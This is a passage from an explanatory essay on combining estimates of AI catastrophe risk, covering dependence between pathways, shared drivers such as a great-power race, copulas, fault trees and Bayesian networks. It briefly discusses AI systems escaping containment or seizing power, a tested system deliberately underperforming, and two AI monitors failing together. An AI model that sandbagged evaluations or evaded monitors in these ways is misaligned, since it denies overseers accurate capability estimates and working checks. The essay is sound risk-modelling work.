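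A few questions about overlaps would have helped more than a longer list. If the experts had said that half the probability of each of the other four catastrophes overlapped with dangerous capabilities, Hunter's method would subtract 10.5, 9.0, 8.3 and 6.4 points from the sum, lowering the upper limit from 89.9% to 55.7%. The lower limit would rise to 32.0%, the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities or weapons. These overlaps are invented, but they show that four more answers could cut the width of the range by almost two thirds and rule out the 63.0% total calculated by assuming independence.

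### Ord's table

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which cover the next hundred years, come with a total, so it is possible to compare the parts with the whole:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
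| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.3% together |
| Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 or less each | 0.02% together |

Ord's entries sum to about 19%. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 17.8%. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%.

We can't infer from Ord's table what he assumed about dependence, because both the entries and the total are rounded. His total of 1 in 6 is lower than the 17.8% that independence would give, which would fit a belief that the risks are positively dependent. But 17.8% is about 1 in 5.6, which also rounds to 1 in 6.

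For Ord's table, adding the estimates instead of assuming independence changes the total by only about one percentage point. The estimates themselves matter much more, and Ord warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Assuming independence, the total would be 11.8% if the AI entry were 1 in 30 and 36.1% if it were 3 in 10.

Even the full range is fairly narrow. The total must lie between 10% and 19%, so the upper limit is about twice the lower one, compared with about four times for the five Delphi figures. Ord's range is narrower because AI accounts for more than half of his sum, while no Delphi category accounts for even a quarter of the Delphi sum. When one pathway makes up most of the sum, the others can't change the total much, however they are related.

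### When the choice of rule matters

The size of the risks matters as well. The next table combines five equally probable risks under the same three assumptions:

| Probability of each risk | Total if they always coincide | Total if independent | Total if they never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.499% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% | 50% |
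| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 100% |

If five pathways each carry a risk of 1% or less, adding the risks gives nearly the same total as assuming independence, because rare independent events almost never happen together. At 5% each, adding gives a total about a tenth higher than assuming independence does. At 20% each, adding gives a total of 100%, which makes a catastrophe certain, while assuming independence leaves almost a one-in-three chance of avoiding all five.

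The sum of the risks is a better guide to the error from adding them than the size of any one risk. If the risks are independent, adding them overstates the total by less than half the square of the sum. That is at most about 0.1 percentage points when the sum is 5%, and 2 points when it is 20%. For the five Delphi figures, the limit is about 40 points and the overstatement is 27.

Dependence still matters when the risks are small. Five risks of 0.1% each give a total of 0.1% if they always coincide and about 0.5% if they are independent. The difference is only 0.4 percentage points, but a fivefold difference in probability matters a great deal for a catastrophe that could kill billions of people.

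### Reporting the whole range

Someone who has only marginal probabilities could report the lower and upper limits on the total instead of choosing a single figure. For the five Delphi categories, the range would be 21.5% to 89.9%. Reporting the range keeps readers from mistaking the sum for the experts' view and shows how much of any single total comes from an assumption about dependence. It also discourages them from dismissing the total because the risks are correlated, since the lower limit holds however strong the correlation is.

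The range is enough to make a decision when every total within it would lead to the same one. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established risk-governance frameworks and require mitigation. If we accept the experts' figures, the lower limit is more than twice that. Growiec and Prettner also argue that even a low probability of AI catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. Their argument depends only on a lower limit on the risk, so leaving out accidents and misuse doesn't weaken it.

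The range is less helpful for judging how much a policy would reduce the total. In the Delphi study's scenario with cost-effective mitigations, the experts' probabilities fall to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for power centralization and 7% for competitive dynamics. The total for these four categories could be anywhere from 21.5% to 77.1% under business as usual, and from 12% to 42% with mitigations. Because these ranges overlap, the separate probabilities alone are not enough to establish that the mitigations would lower the total.

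The chance of at least one catastrophe can rise even if all four probabilities fall. Suppose two catastrophes have a 20% chance each and always happen together, so the chance of at least one is also 20%. A policy that cuts each to 12% but stops them from happening together would raise the chance of at least one to 24%. Real mitigations probably lower the total, especially if they address a cause that several pathways share. To work out by how much, a forecaster would have to estimate how the pathways depend on one another with and without the mitigations.

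## When several pathways share a driver

When Anna's bus and train are both late, snow is usually the reason. If she estimates the chance of each delay separately for snowy and clear mornings, she doesn't have to guess directly how often both are late. Forecasters can do the same for AI catastrophe by picking a driver that several pathways share, estimating the probability of each pathway with and without it, and averaging the results.

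### Separating the cases

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that AI leads to at least a million deaths in the next twenty years. She considers three pathways: an accident with a system its developers can't control, an attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design, and a war that AI helped to start. All three seem more likely to her if the great powers race to build more powerful AI, and she gives such a race a 30% chance. Her estimates, which are invented for this example, are:

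| | Race (30%) | No race (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 40% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Attack | 30% | 4% | 11.8% |
| War | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |
| At least one | 66.4% | 10.6% | 27.4% |

To fill in the bottom row, she first assumes that there is a race. The chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6%, so the chance of at least one is 66.4%. Without a race, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 = 89.4%, which leaves 10.6%. She then weights the two results by the probability of each case:

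P(at least one) = 0.30 × 0.664 + 0.70 × 0.1062 = 0.274

The driver can have more than two states, such as no race, a mild race and an intense one. In general, with d standing for a state of the driver and Σ for a sum over all its states:

P(at least one) = Σ P(d) × [1 − (1 − P(A₁ given d)) × … × (1 − P(Aₙ given d))]

The formula assumes that the pathways are independent within each state, so that nothing links them except the driver. This is weaker than assuming overall independence. If an accident happens, the forecaster should raise her probability of a race from 30% to 77%, since most accidents happen in races. That raises her probability of an attack from 11.8% to 24.1%. But if she already knew there was a race, the accident would not change her probability of an attack.

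Adding the three overall probabilities would give 34.7%, and treating them as independent would give 31.0%. Both are too high because the race makes the catastrophes coincide more often. Toby Ord also expects most pairs of existential risks to be positively correlated, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on his book. The notes say he recommends calculating the total as if the risks were independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, which here gives 31.0%, 15.5% and 34.7%. This range shows how much dependence could matter, but narrowing it to 27.4% requires an estimate of the driver.

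Worlds where the race happens contribute 19.9 points (0.30 × 66.4%) of the 27.4-point total, or about 73% of the risk. Listing those 19.9 points as a fourth risk, like adding snow to Anna's list, would raise the sum from 34.7% to 54.6%.

### Choosing a driver

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, then one causes the other or they have a common cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*). A forecaster who thinks two pathways are correlated can therefore ask which explanation she has in mind. Conditioning on a shared driver accounts only for correlation that comes from a common cause.

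The driver also has to be uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a common cause creates a correlation only if it is neither certain to occur nor certain not to. AI companies already compete, so the existence of competition can't explain why catastrophes would coincide in some futures and not others, but how intense it becomes can. If a race between the great powers became certain, the forecaster's probabilities for the pathways would be 40%, 30% and 20%, and the independence formula would correctly give a combined probability of 66.4%.

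A driver can be an unknown fact as well as an event. For example, nobody knows how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems do what their developers intend, and that difficulty affects several pathways. The forecaster can treat "hard" and "easy" as two states and give each a probability, even though one of them is already true.

A single driver may not explain every correlation between pathways, however. In *Common-causes are not common common-causes*, Hofer-Szabo, Rédei and Szabo derive a condition that two correlations must meet for a single common cause to explain both, and show that some pairs of correlations violate it. Even if a race fully explained why accidents and attacks coincide, it might not explain why attacks and wars do.

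### Adding a second driver

Suppose the forecaster realises that lax safety rules also make all three catastrophes more likely. She puts the chance of lax rules at 50% in a race and 20% without one. She now has four cases:

| Case | Probability | Accident | Attack | War | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, lax rules | 15% | 60% | 45% | 30% | 84.6% |
| Race, strict rules | 15% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 38.8% |
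| No race, lax rules | 14% | 13% | 12% | 6% | 28.0% |
| No race, strict rules | 56% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 5.9% |

These numbers agree with her earlier ones. In a race, for example, the probability of an accident is still 40% on average. But the total falls from 27.4% to 25.7%, because lax rules make the catastrophes coincide even more often than the race alone did. If a forecaster leaves out a driver that makes every pathway more likely, her total will be too high.

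She must also account for the relationship between the drivers. Lax rules have a 29% probability overall, so multiplying 30% by 29%, as if the drivers were independent, would give the case with both drivers a probability of only 8.7% instead of 15%. That case is the most dangerous of the four, and the error would lower the total to 24.2%.

Each additional yes-or-no driver doubles the number of cases, so ten drivers would require 1,024. A diagram of which drivers affect which pathways can reduce the work. It is probably best to begin with the driver that changes the estimates most and stop when adding another would make little difference. In this example, the second driver lowers the total by less than two percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the 40% estimate for an accident.

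### Drivers with opposite effects

Some conditions make one catastrophe more likely and another less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a government will merge all advanced AI work into one heavily guarded project. The merger would make it easier for the project's leaders to seize power, but harder for terrorists to get hold of a dangerous model. Say that with the merger, the chance of a power grab is 20% and the chance of a terrorist catastrophe is 4%. Without it, the chance of a power grab is 4% and the chance of a terrorist catastrophe is 20%.

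Each catastrophe then has an overall probability of 12%. Treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one at 22.6%, but the correct figure is 23.2%, because the merger makes the two catastrophes less likely to coincide.

The chance of at least one catastrophe is also 23.2% whether or not the merger happens. Stopping the merger would lower the risk of a power grab by 16 points and raise the risk of catastrophic terrorism by 16, so anyone who looked at only one of these pathways would wrongly conclude that it changed the overall risk.

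### Pathways that cause each other

The attack in the main example might also start a war, if the victims blamed a rival state. The attack and the war would then not be independent, even if we knew whether there was a race. The effect on the total depends on what the forecaster meant by a 20% chance of war in a race.

If the 20% chance of war includes wars started by an attack, the overall total is too high. Suppose that in a race the chance of war is 48% after an attack and 8% without one, which averages 20%. The chance of avoiding all three catastrophes in a race is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.92 = 38.6%, instead of 33.6%, and the overall total falls from 27.4% to 25.8%.

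If the 20% is the chance of war when no attack has happened, the total stays at 27.4%. A war that follows an attack doesn't raise the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the attack already counts as one. The link between attack and war still makes the future worse, because more of the bad futures contain two catastrophes. If an attack raises the chance of war to 48%, for example, the overall chance of war in a race is 28.4%.

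### Dependence without a named driver

A forecaster who thinks that pathways are related but can't say why can use a *copula*, a function that combines their individual probabilities into joint ones and lets her choose how strongly the pathways depend on each other. The best-known kind, the Gaussian copula, gives each pathway a hidden score that follows a bell curve. A pathway occurs if its score passes a threshold, which for a pathway with a 10% probability is the level that 10% of scores exceed. The forecaster chooses the correlation between the scores, and a computer calculates how often several pass their thresholds together.

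A Gaussian copula saves an analyst from naming a driver, but it handles rare events badly, because the rarer the catastrophes are, the closer it comes to treating them as independent. Suppose she sets the correlation between two scores at 0.5. If each catastrophe has a probability of 10% and one occurs, the probability of the other rises to about 32%. If each starts at 1%, the other rises to 13%, and if each starts at 0.1%, it rises to only 5%.

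A shared driver can link rare catastrophes much more strongly than the copula did. Suppose two catastrophes can happen only in an extreme race that has a 0.2% chance, and each independently has a 50% chance if the race occurs. Each then has an overall probability of 0.1%, but if one occurs, the probability of the other is 50%, ten times what the copula gave. Other copulas, such as one based on Student's t-distribution, keep rare events linked, but the forecaster must choose how strong that link is, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

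Correlations between the events themselves are also hard to guess. In the main example, an accident doubles the chance of an attack, yet the correlation between the two is only 0.16. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give the limits on how correlated two yes-or-no events can be. An event with a 10% probability and one with a 0.1% probability can't have a correlation above 0.1, even if the rarer one never happens without the other, so a forecaster who calls these two risks "50% correlated" is describing something impossible. Bernard and colleagues add that with three or more risks, even the correlations between all the pairs don't fully determine how the risks depend on one another.

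For AI catastrophes, naming a shared driver is usually better than estimating a correlation between two hidden scores. People can argue about whether a great-power race has a 30% chance and may find evidence about it. They would have a much harder time saying what evidence would show that the correlation is 0.5 rather than 0.3.

### Fewer disasters, but more at once

As with Anna's delays, the link makes at least one catastrophe less likely and several together more likely:

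| Number of catastrophes | With the shared driver | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Exactly one | 20.7% | 27.4% |
| Exactly two | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| All three | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The chance of two or more catastrophes rises from 3.6% to 6.6%, and the chance of all three becomes about five times as high. The average number of catastrophes is 0.347 in both columns because it is the sum of the three overall probabilities.

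Bernard and colleagues prove a general version of this for two people who might die. One has a 1/2 chance of dying and the other a 1/4 chance, so the expected number of deaths is 0.75 however their risks are related:

| How the risks are related | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| As correlated as possible | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| Independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| Never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |

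If each person's risk stays the same, more correlation increases the chance that both die and the chance that neither does. Bernard and colleagues call the first row the most "catastrophic" distribution because its deaths are the most concentrated. They don't assume that society should avoid such concentration.

Whether it is worse for AI catastrophes to coincide depends on how their harms combine. If each kills a million people and the deaths add up, the expected number of deaths is the same with or without the shared driver. If humanity could recover from one catastrophe but not from two in quick succession, the driver makes things worse, because it raises the chance of more than one from 3.6% to 6.6%. If any one of them would cause extinction, the others can add no further harm, so the driver makes things better by lowering the chance of at least one.

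### What prevention saves

Overlap can also make people count the benefits of prevention twice. Accidents have an overall probability of 15.5%, so it seems that preventing all of them would cut the total by 15.5 points. It would cut the total by only 10.0, because in the other 5.5 an attack or a war happens anyway. The same applies to each of the other options:

| What someone prevents | Risk that seems to disappear | Actual fall in the total |
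|---|---|---|
| Every accident | 15.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Every attack | 11.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Every war | 7.4 points | 3.8 points |
| The race | 19.9 points | 16.7 points |

If three organisations each prevented one pathway and claimed credit for its full probability, their claims would total 34.7 points, more than the whole risk of 27.4. Preventing all three catastrophes would remove all of that risk, but the actual savings in the first three rows add up to only 20.7 points. Preventing one pathway alone helps only in futures where no other catastrophe happens. Once someone has prevented accidents, preventing attacks becomes more valuable, because a future saved from an attack is less likely to end in another catastrophe.

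Preventing the race reduces the risk more than preventing any single pathway does, but not by the full 19.9 points. Futures without a race still have a 10.6% chance of catastrophe, so 3.2 of those points would remain (0.30 × 10.6%). Preventing both the race and accidents would reduce the risk by 21.4 points, which is less than the 26.7 points from adding their separate reductions.

The 16.7 points also depend on the race being a cause of danger and not merely a sign of it. The calculation assumes that preventing the race would lower the risk to what it is in worlds where no race would have happened anyway. But if hostility between states makes both races and wars more likely, a treaty that ended the race and left the states just as hostile might prevent few of the wars.

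Ord makes a similar estimate for war between great powers. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* quotes his judgement that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Since he puts the total at one in six, that is about 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the individual risks in his table. Those points are already included in the table under AI, pandemics and other causes. Ord's estimate alone doesn't determine how dangerous a great-power war would be, because that also depends on how likely the war is. The existential risk would be 15% without a war. With one, it would be about 23% if the chance of war were 20%, and about 18% if the chance were 50%.

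Ord suggests that if risks are equally easy to reduce, or if nobody knows which are easier, the world should divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four readers for a red-teaming exercise, calls his mathematics of combining risks "very solid". But it objects that he never justifies the proportional rule and barely tries to estimate which risks are easier to reduce. "Contribution to the total" is also ambiguous when risks overlap. An accident could count as 15.5 points or as 10.0, and 10.0 is more useful for deciding what to prevent first.

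### Spending when every risk must be survived

Few people can eliminate a risk entirely, so they usually have to decide how to divide money among several. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied this problem in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, for independent risks that humanity must all survive. The chance of surviving them all is then the product of the chances of surviving each one. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6%, while 4% × 80% is 3.2%.

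To find the best way to divide a budget, Elga and colleagues assume that each dollar spent on a given risk improves the chance of surviving it by the same amount. They divide the chance of surviving each risk by the improvement a dollar would buy, and call the result *complacency*. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest complacency. As the chance of surviving that risk improves, its complacency rises until it reaches that of the next risk, and money should then go to both. Money should go to a risk if it is cheap to reduce or if humanity is currently unlikely to survive it.

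The researchers then tested whether people allocate money this way. In each task, participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three disasters to minimise the chance that any of them occurred. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending would reduce it. The researchers gave each participant six of 120 tasks. Across two experiments, 2,072 people from an online panel in the US completed the tasks and passed an attention check.

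Participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to disasters that were cheap to reduce, but not enough to the ones humanity was least likely to survive. The second experiment described the tasks in terms of survival instead of disaster, and also showed some participants the factor by which spending the whole budget on a disaster would multiply the chance of surviving it. Neither change improved their choices. The factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about 34% of the others.

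How much these mistakes would lower the chance of survival depends on the risks. In the example with 4% and 40%, the best plan is to spend 60% of the budget on the first risk, which gives a 3.92% chance of surviving both. An even split gives 3.90%. But suppose the survival chances are 10% and 80%, and the whole budget would add 30 points to the first or 10 to the second. Spending everything on the first gives a 32% chance of surviving both, while an even split gives only about 21%.

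Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of listing interventions one by one. This would also help when risks share a driver, because the total can account for overlaps that a list of separate benefits leaves out. The researchers note that they studied members of the public, not policymakers, and that in practice each additional dollar usually buys less than the last.

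When Adam Elga, who co-wrote the study, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Vasco questioned whether the effect matters for real risks. In the study's sample task, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity had less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three. Vasco thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%. When every risk is small, the reductions nearly add up, and money should go wherever it achieves the largest reduction.

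Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and said that Ord notes the same in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Vasco replied that risks of 10% are low enough for this to hold. Elga then calculated that, with two risks whose chances of survival are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than an equal improvement to the second. With 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. He concluded that the difference is modest when each risk has a survival chance above 90%.

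By that standard, the effect is small for most published estimates. Ord gives 10% for AI and about 3.3% for engineered pandemics. If the two were independent, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would reduce the combined risk by about 7% more than cutting the pandemic risk by one point. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

*A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* applies similar reasoning to people choosing which risk to work on. It argues that they should choose the cause where they would most reduce total risk, which may not be the one where their effect looks largest in isolation. In a discussion of a model of this kind, a reader doubted that uncertainties about different risks were independent, since many, such as humanity's chance of recovering from a collapse, affect several risks at once. Jonas, who made the model,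 replied that they would often be independent. Assuming independence may be reasonable for AI and asteroids, but is much harder to defend for accidents, attacks and wars that all become more likely in the same AI race.

A shared driver can make the effect important even when the overall risks look small. In the main example, the overall chance of avoiding an accident is 84.5% and the chance of avoiding a war is 92.6%, which suggests that cutting the accident risk by one point is worth about 10% more than cutting the war risk by one point. During a race, though, the chances are 60% and 80%. Cutting the accident risk by one point then lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by 0.56 points, a third more than the 0.42 points from the same cut in war risk.

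## Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A forecaster can track one or two shared drivers in a table, but a realistic account of an AI catastrophe may involve dozens of conditions, which are easier to manage in a diagram. A *fault tree* shows which combinations of events would cause an outcome, and a *Bayesian network* shows which events affect the probabilities of others.

### How a fault tree works

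A fault tree starts with the outcome at the top and works down to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The branches end in *basic events*, which the analyst assigns probabilities to and doesn't break down further.

Suppose she is worried about thieves stealing a powerful AI model, an event she calls D and gives a 30% chance. There is a 40% chance that a terrorist group is ready to use such a model to make a pathogen (B), and a 50% chance that a criminal gang is ready to use one to shut down power grids (C). The three events are independent. A catastrophe happens if D occurs with B or if D occurs with C, so the branches have probabilities of 12% and 15%. She could combine them in three ways:

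| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the branches | 0.12 + 0.15 | 27% |
| Treat the branches as independent | 1 − 0.88 × 0.85 | 25.2% |
| Simplify the tree first | 0.30 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.50) | 21% |

Only the last is right. Both branches require the same theft, so treating them as independent wrongly gives the thieves two separate chances to steal the model, one for the terrorists and one for the gang. "D and B, or D and C" simplifies to "D, and either B or C", where D appears only once.

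In a larger tree, a computer does this by listing the *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the outcome, and it is minimal if the outcome would no longer follow without any one of them. Here the minimal cut sets are {D, B}, with a probability of 12%, and {D, C}, with a probability of 15%. Both are complete when D, B and C all occur, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 6%. The total is therefore 12 + 15 − 6 = 21%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two branches would count D twice and give an overlap of only 1.8%.

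The list also removes redundant branches. A colleague might add a branch in which thieves steal the model, terrorists make a pathogen and hospitals run out of beds. If the first two events are enough for a catastrophe, {D, B} already covers every such case, so the longer set isn't minimal.

This works only if the tree uses the same name for an event everywhere it appears. If one branch begins with "stolen model" and the other begins with "proliferation" for the same event, the computer will treat them as two events and return 25.2%.

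### Failures with a common cause

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Reactors have backup systems, so a serious accident usually requires several safeguards to fail together. If two pumps each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time.

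But a flood or a maintenance mistake could disable both pumps at once, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through cables serving many of the plant's safety systems.

If the analyst knows about a common cause, she can put it in the tree as a basic event under both pumps, and the cut sets will count it once. Causes she can't identify are harder to handle. For some of these, the Reactor Safety Study calculated a lower limit by assuming independence and an upper limit by assuming complete dependence, then took the geometric mean. For the two pumps, the limits are 0.01% and 1%, so the geometric mean is 0.1%. That is plausible, but nothing about the pumps implies that the true probability is the geometric mean of the limits.

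In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Lewis report approved of fault trees as a method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, partly because it had no adequate way to quantify common-cause failures. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low.

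Karl Fleming, a reliability engineer, had meanwhile proposed the *beta-factor model*, which replaces the geometric mean with a quantity that engineers can try to measure. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable all the safeguards together, and that the other failures are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then for two of them:

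P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have shared causes, the shared causes make both fail 0.1% of the time. Their independent failures coincide another 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%, of the time. Both safeguards therefore fail together about 0.108% of the time, almost eleven times the 0.01% expected if all their failures were independent.

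Since shared causes account for most of the joint failures, adding another safeguard of the same kind does little:

| Arrangement | Chance that all safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% |
| The same with a third safeguard added | 0.100% |
| Two safeguards that each fail half as often | 0.052% |
| Two safeguards with a hundredth of failures shared | 0.020% |

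Making the two safeguards less alike helps more than making each twice as reliable. For AI, the safeguards might be two monitors that check another system's actions for signs of danger. If both learned from the same examples, they might miss the same trick. Engineers can estimate β, the share of failures common to both safeguards, from past failure records for pumps and valves, but for AI monitors it would mostly be a guess. If half the failures were shared instead of a tenth, both monitors would fail at once 0.50% of the time.

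As with Anna's delays, positive dependence lowers the chance that at least one of several pathways leads to catastrophe and raises the chance that several safeguards all fail. If two pathways each have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, a tenth of it from a shared cause, the chance that at least one does so is 1.89%, about a twentieth lower than the 1.99% under independence. If two safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing, with the same fraction shared, the chance that both fail is almost eleven times what it would be under independence. An analyst who assumes independence throughout a tree of rare events will therefore usually make a much larger relative error at the AND gates than at the OR gates.

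### How a Bayesian network works

A fault tree works well for causes that either trigger the outcome or don't. A Bayesian network can also represent a cause such as a race between great powers, which makes an accident more likely without guaranteeing one. Each event is a *node*, and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. The nodes with arrows into a node are called its parents. Every node has a *conditional table*, which gives the event's probability for each combination of parent events happening or not happening.

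The earlier example with a race and lax safety rules is already a small network. An arrow runs from the race to lax rules, and arrows run from both to each of the three catastrophes:

| Node | Parents | Probabilities in its table |
|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 1 |
| Lax rules | Race | 2 |
| Accident | Race, lax rules | 4 |
| Attack | Race, lax rules | 4 |
| War | Race, lax rules | 4 |

The forecaster has to supply 15 probabilities, rather than the 31 she would need without the diagram to cover every combination of the five events. She needs fewer because the missing arrows represent assumptions of conditional independence. For example, there is no arrow from attack to war, so once she knows about the race and the rules, learning of an attack doesn't change her probability of war.

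To find the probability of any complete story, she multiplies one number from each table. A race with lax rules that leads to an accident, but not to an attack or a war, has a probability of 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.70, or about 3.5%. In general:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × P(x₂ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

The 30% probability of a race appears only once in this product, even though the race affects every other node. Exactly one of the 32 possible stories will come true, so she can add the probabilities of those with at least one catastrophe without double counting. The sum is 25.7%, the same as she got by conditioning on the two drivers.

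A network also keeps her from counting a piece of evidence twice. Suppose an accident happens. She enters it at one node, and a computer recalculates the other probabilities. The probability of lax rules rises from 29% to 70%, and the probability of an attack rises from 11.8% to 30.7%. Because she doesn't adjust each estimate separately, she can't raise two of them and forget that both rest on the same event.

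This protection covers only what the network represents as a single node. If she added "pressure to be first" beside "race", and people judged the effect of each without considering the other, the same danger could be counted twice.

### ASI-PATH and MTAIR

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH for one kind of catastrophe. In their scenario, humans build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and able to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for this to end in catastrophe:

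- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Further layers break some of these down. A seed AI might be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. The emulation branch has its own AND gate, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Barrett and Baum also added arrows for possible interventions. For example, review boards for risky research could affect which projects go ahead and whether developers try to contain the result.

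Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. Anyone who fills them in should be wary of multiplying six marginal probabilities. The tree requires both containment and safe goals to fail, and a careless developer would be more likely to fail at both, so ignoring that link would make the total too low.

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project also began with a qualitative map of how the main arguments about AI risk depend on one another. In 2023 its members published a quantified model that anyone can run in a web browser. The model has roughly 150 linked parts and is built around Joe Carlsmith's six-step argument that AI systems might permanently seize power from humans. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of several researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' answers vary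 enormously, but the median probability they imply for an existential catastrophe is 9.15%.

Because the reviewers disagree so much, the model can replace each single probability with a distribution of possible values. It treats the distributions for the six steps as independent, which its makers concede is probably wrong. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to make AI safe may be too optimistic about several steps at once.

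### SaferAI's cyberattack models

More recent models cover narrower risks in much more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, that places small fault trees inside a Bayesian network. Besides AND and OR gates, the trees use a CHOICE gate for an attacker who can take only one of several routes. If one route works 40% of the time and another 30%, an attacker who could try both independently would succeed 58% of the time, but one who has to choose, and picks the better route 60% of the time, would succeed 36% of the time.

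When two routes share a step, the method calculates that step directly instead of combining the totals for the routes. This correction reduced 25.2% to 21% in the stolen-model example. If several steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, that cause can become their common parent.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates expected annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimated these factors for attackers without AI, then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve problems of a given difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

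The AI's benchmark scores are shared parents in the network, which can greatly change the result. Suppose AI is equally likely to be weak, leaving all four factors unchanged, or strong, doubling each of them. Each factor is then 1.5 times its original value on average, and multiplying the four averages gives about 5.1 times the original damage. But the factors double together or not at all, so the damage is equally likely to be unchanged or 16 times the original, and the true average is 8.5 times the original.

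In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage. These systems solved about 55% of the Cybench problems and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every problem. No single factor explained the increases, and AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let experts see exactly where they disagree.

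These models estimate annual damage in dollars, so they don't provide a probability of catastrophe that could go into a total. They can also still contain hidden dependences. For example, more criminals may attempt an attack as it becomes more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues don't model this link. They also warn that testers may fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or that the system may deliberately perform badly. Either problem would cause every model that relies on the test scores to underestimate the risk.

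Bayesian networks could also help define the thresholds at which an AI model would require stronger safeguards. AI companies have published such thresholds, but many depend on vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes defining them with probabilities from a network that can combine different kinds of evidence, and illustrates the approach with phishing. The network includes defences as well as attacks. The paper doesn't recommend a particular threshold.

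### Disputes about the structure

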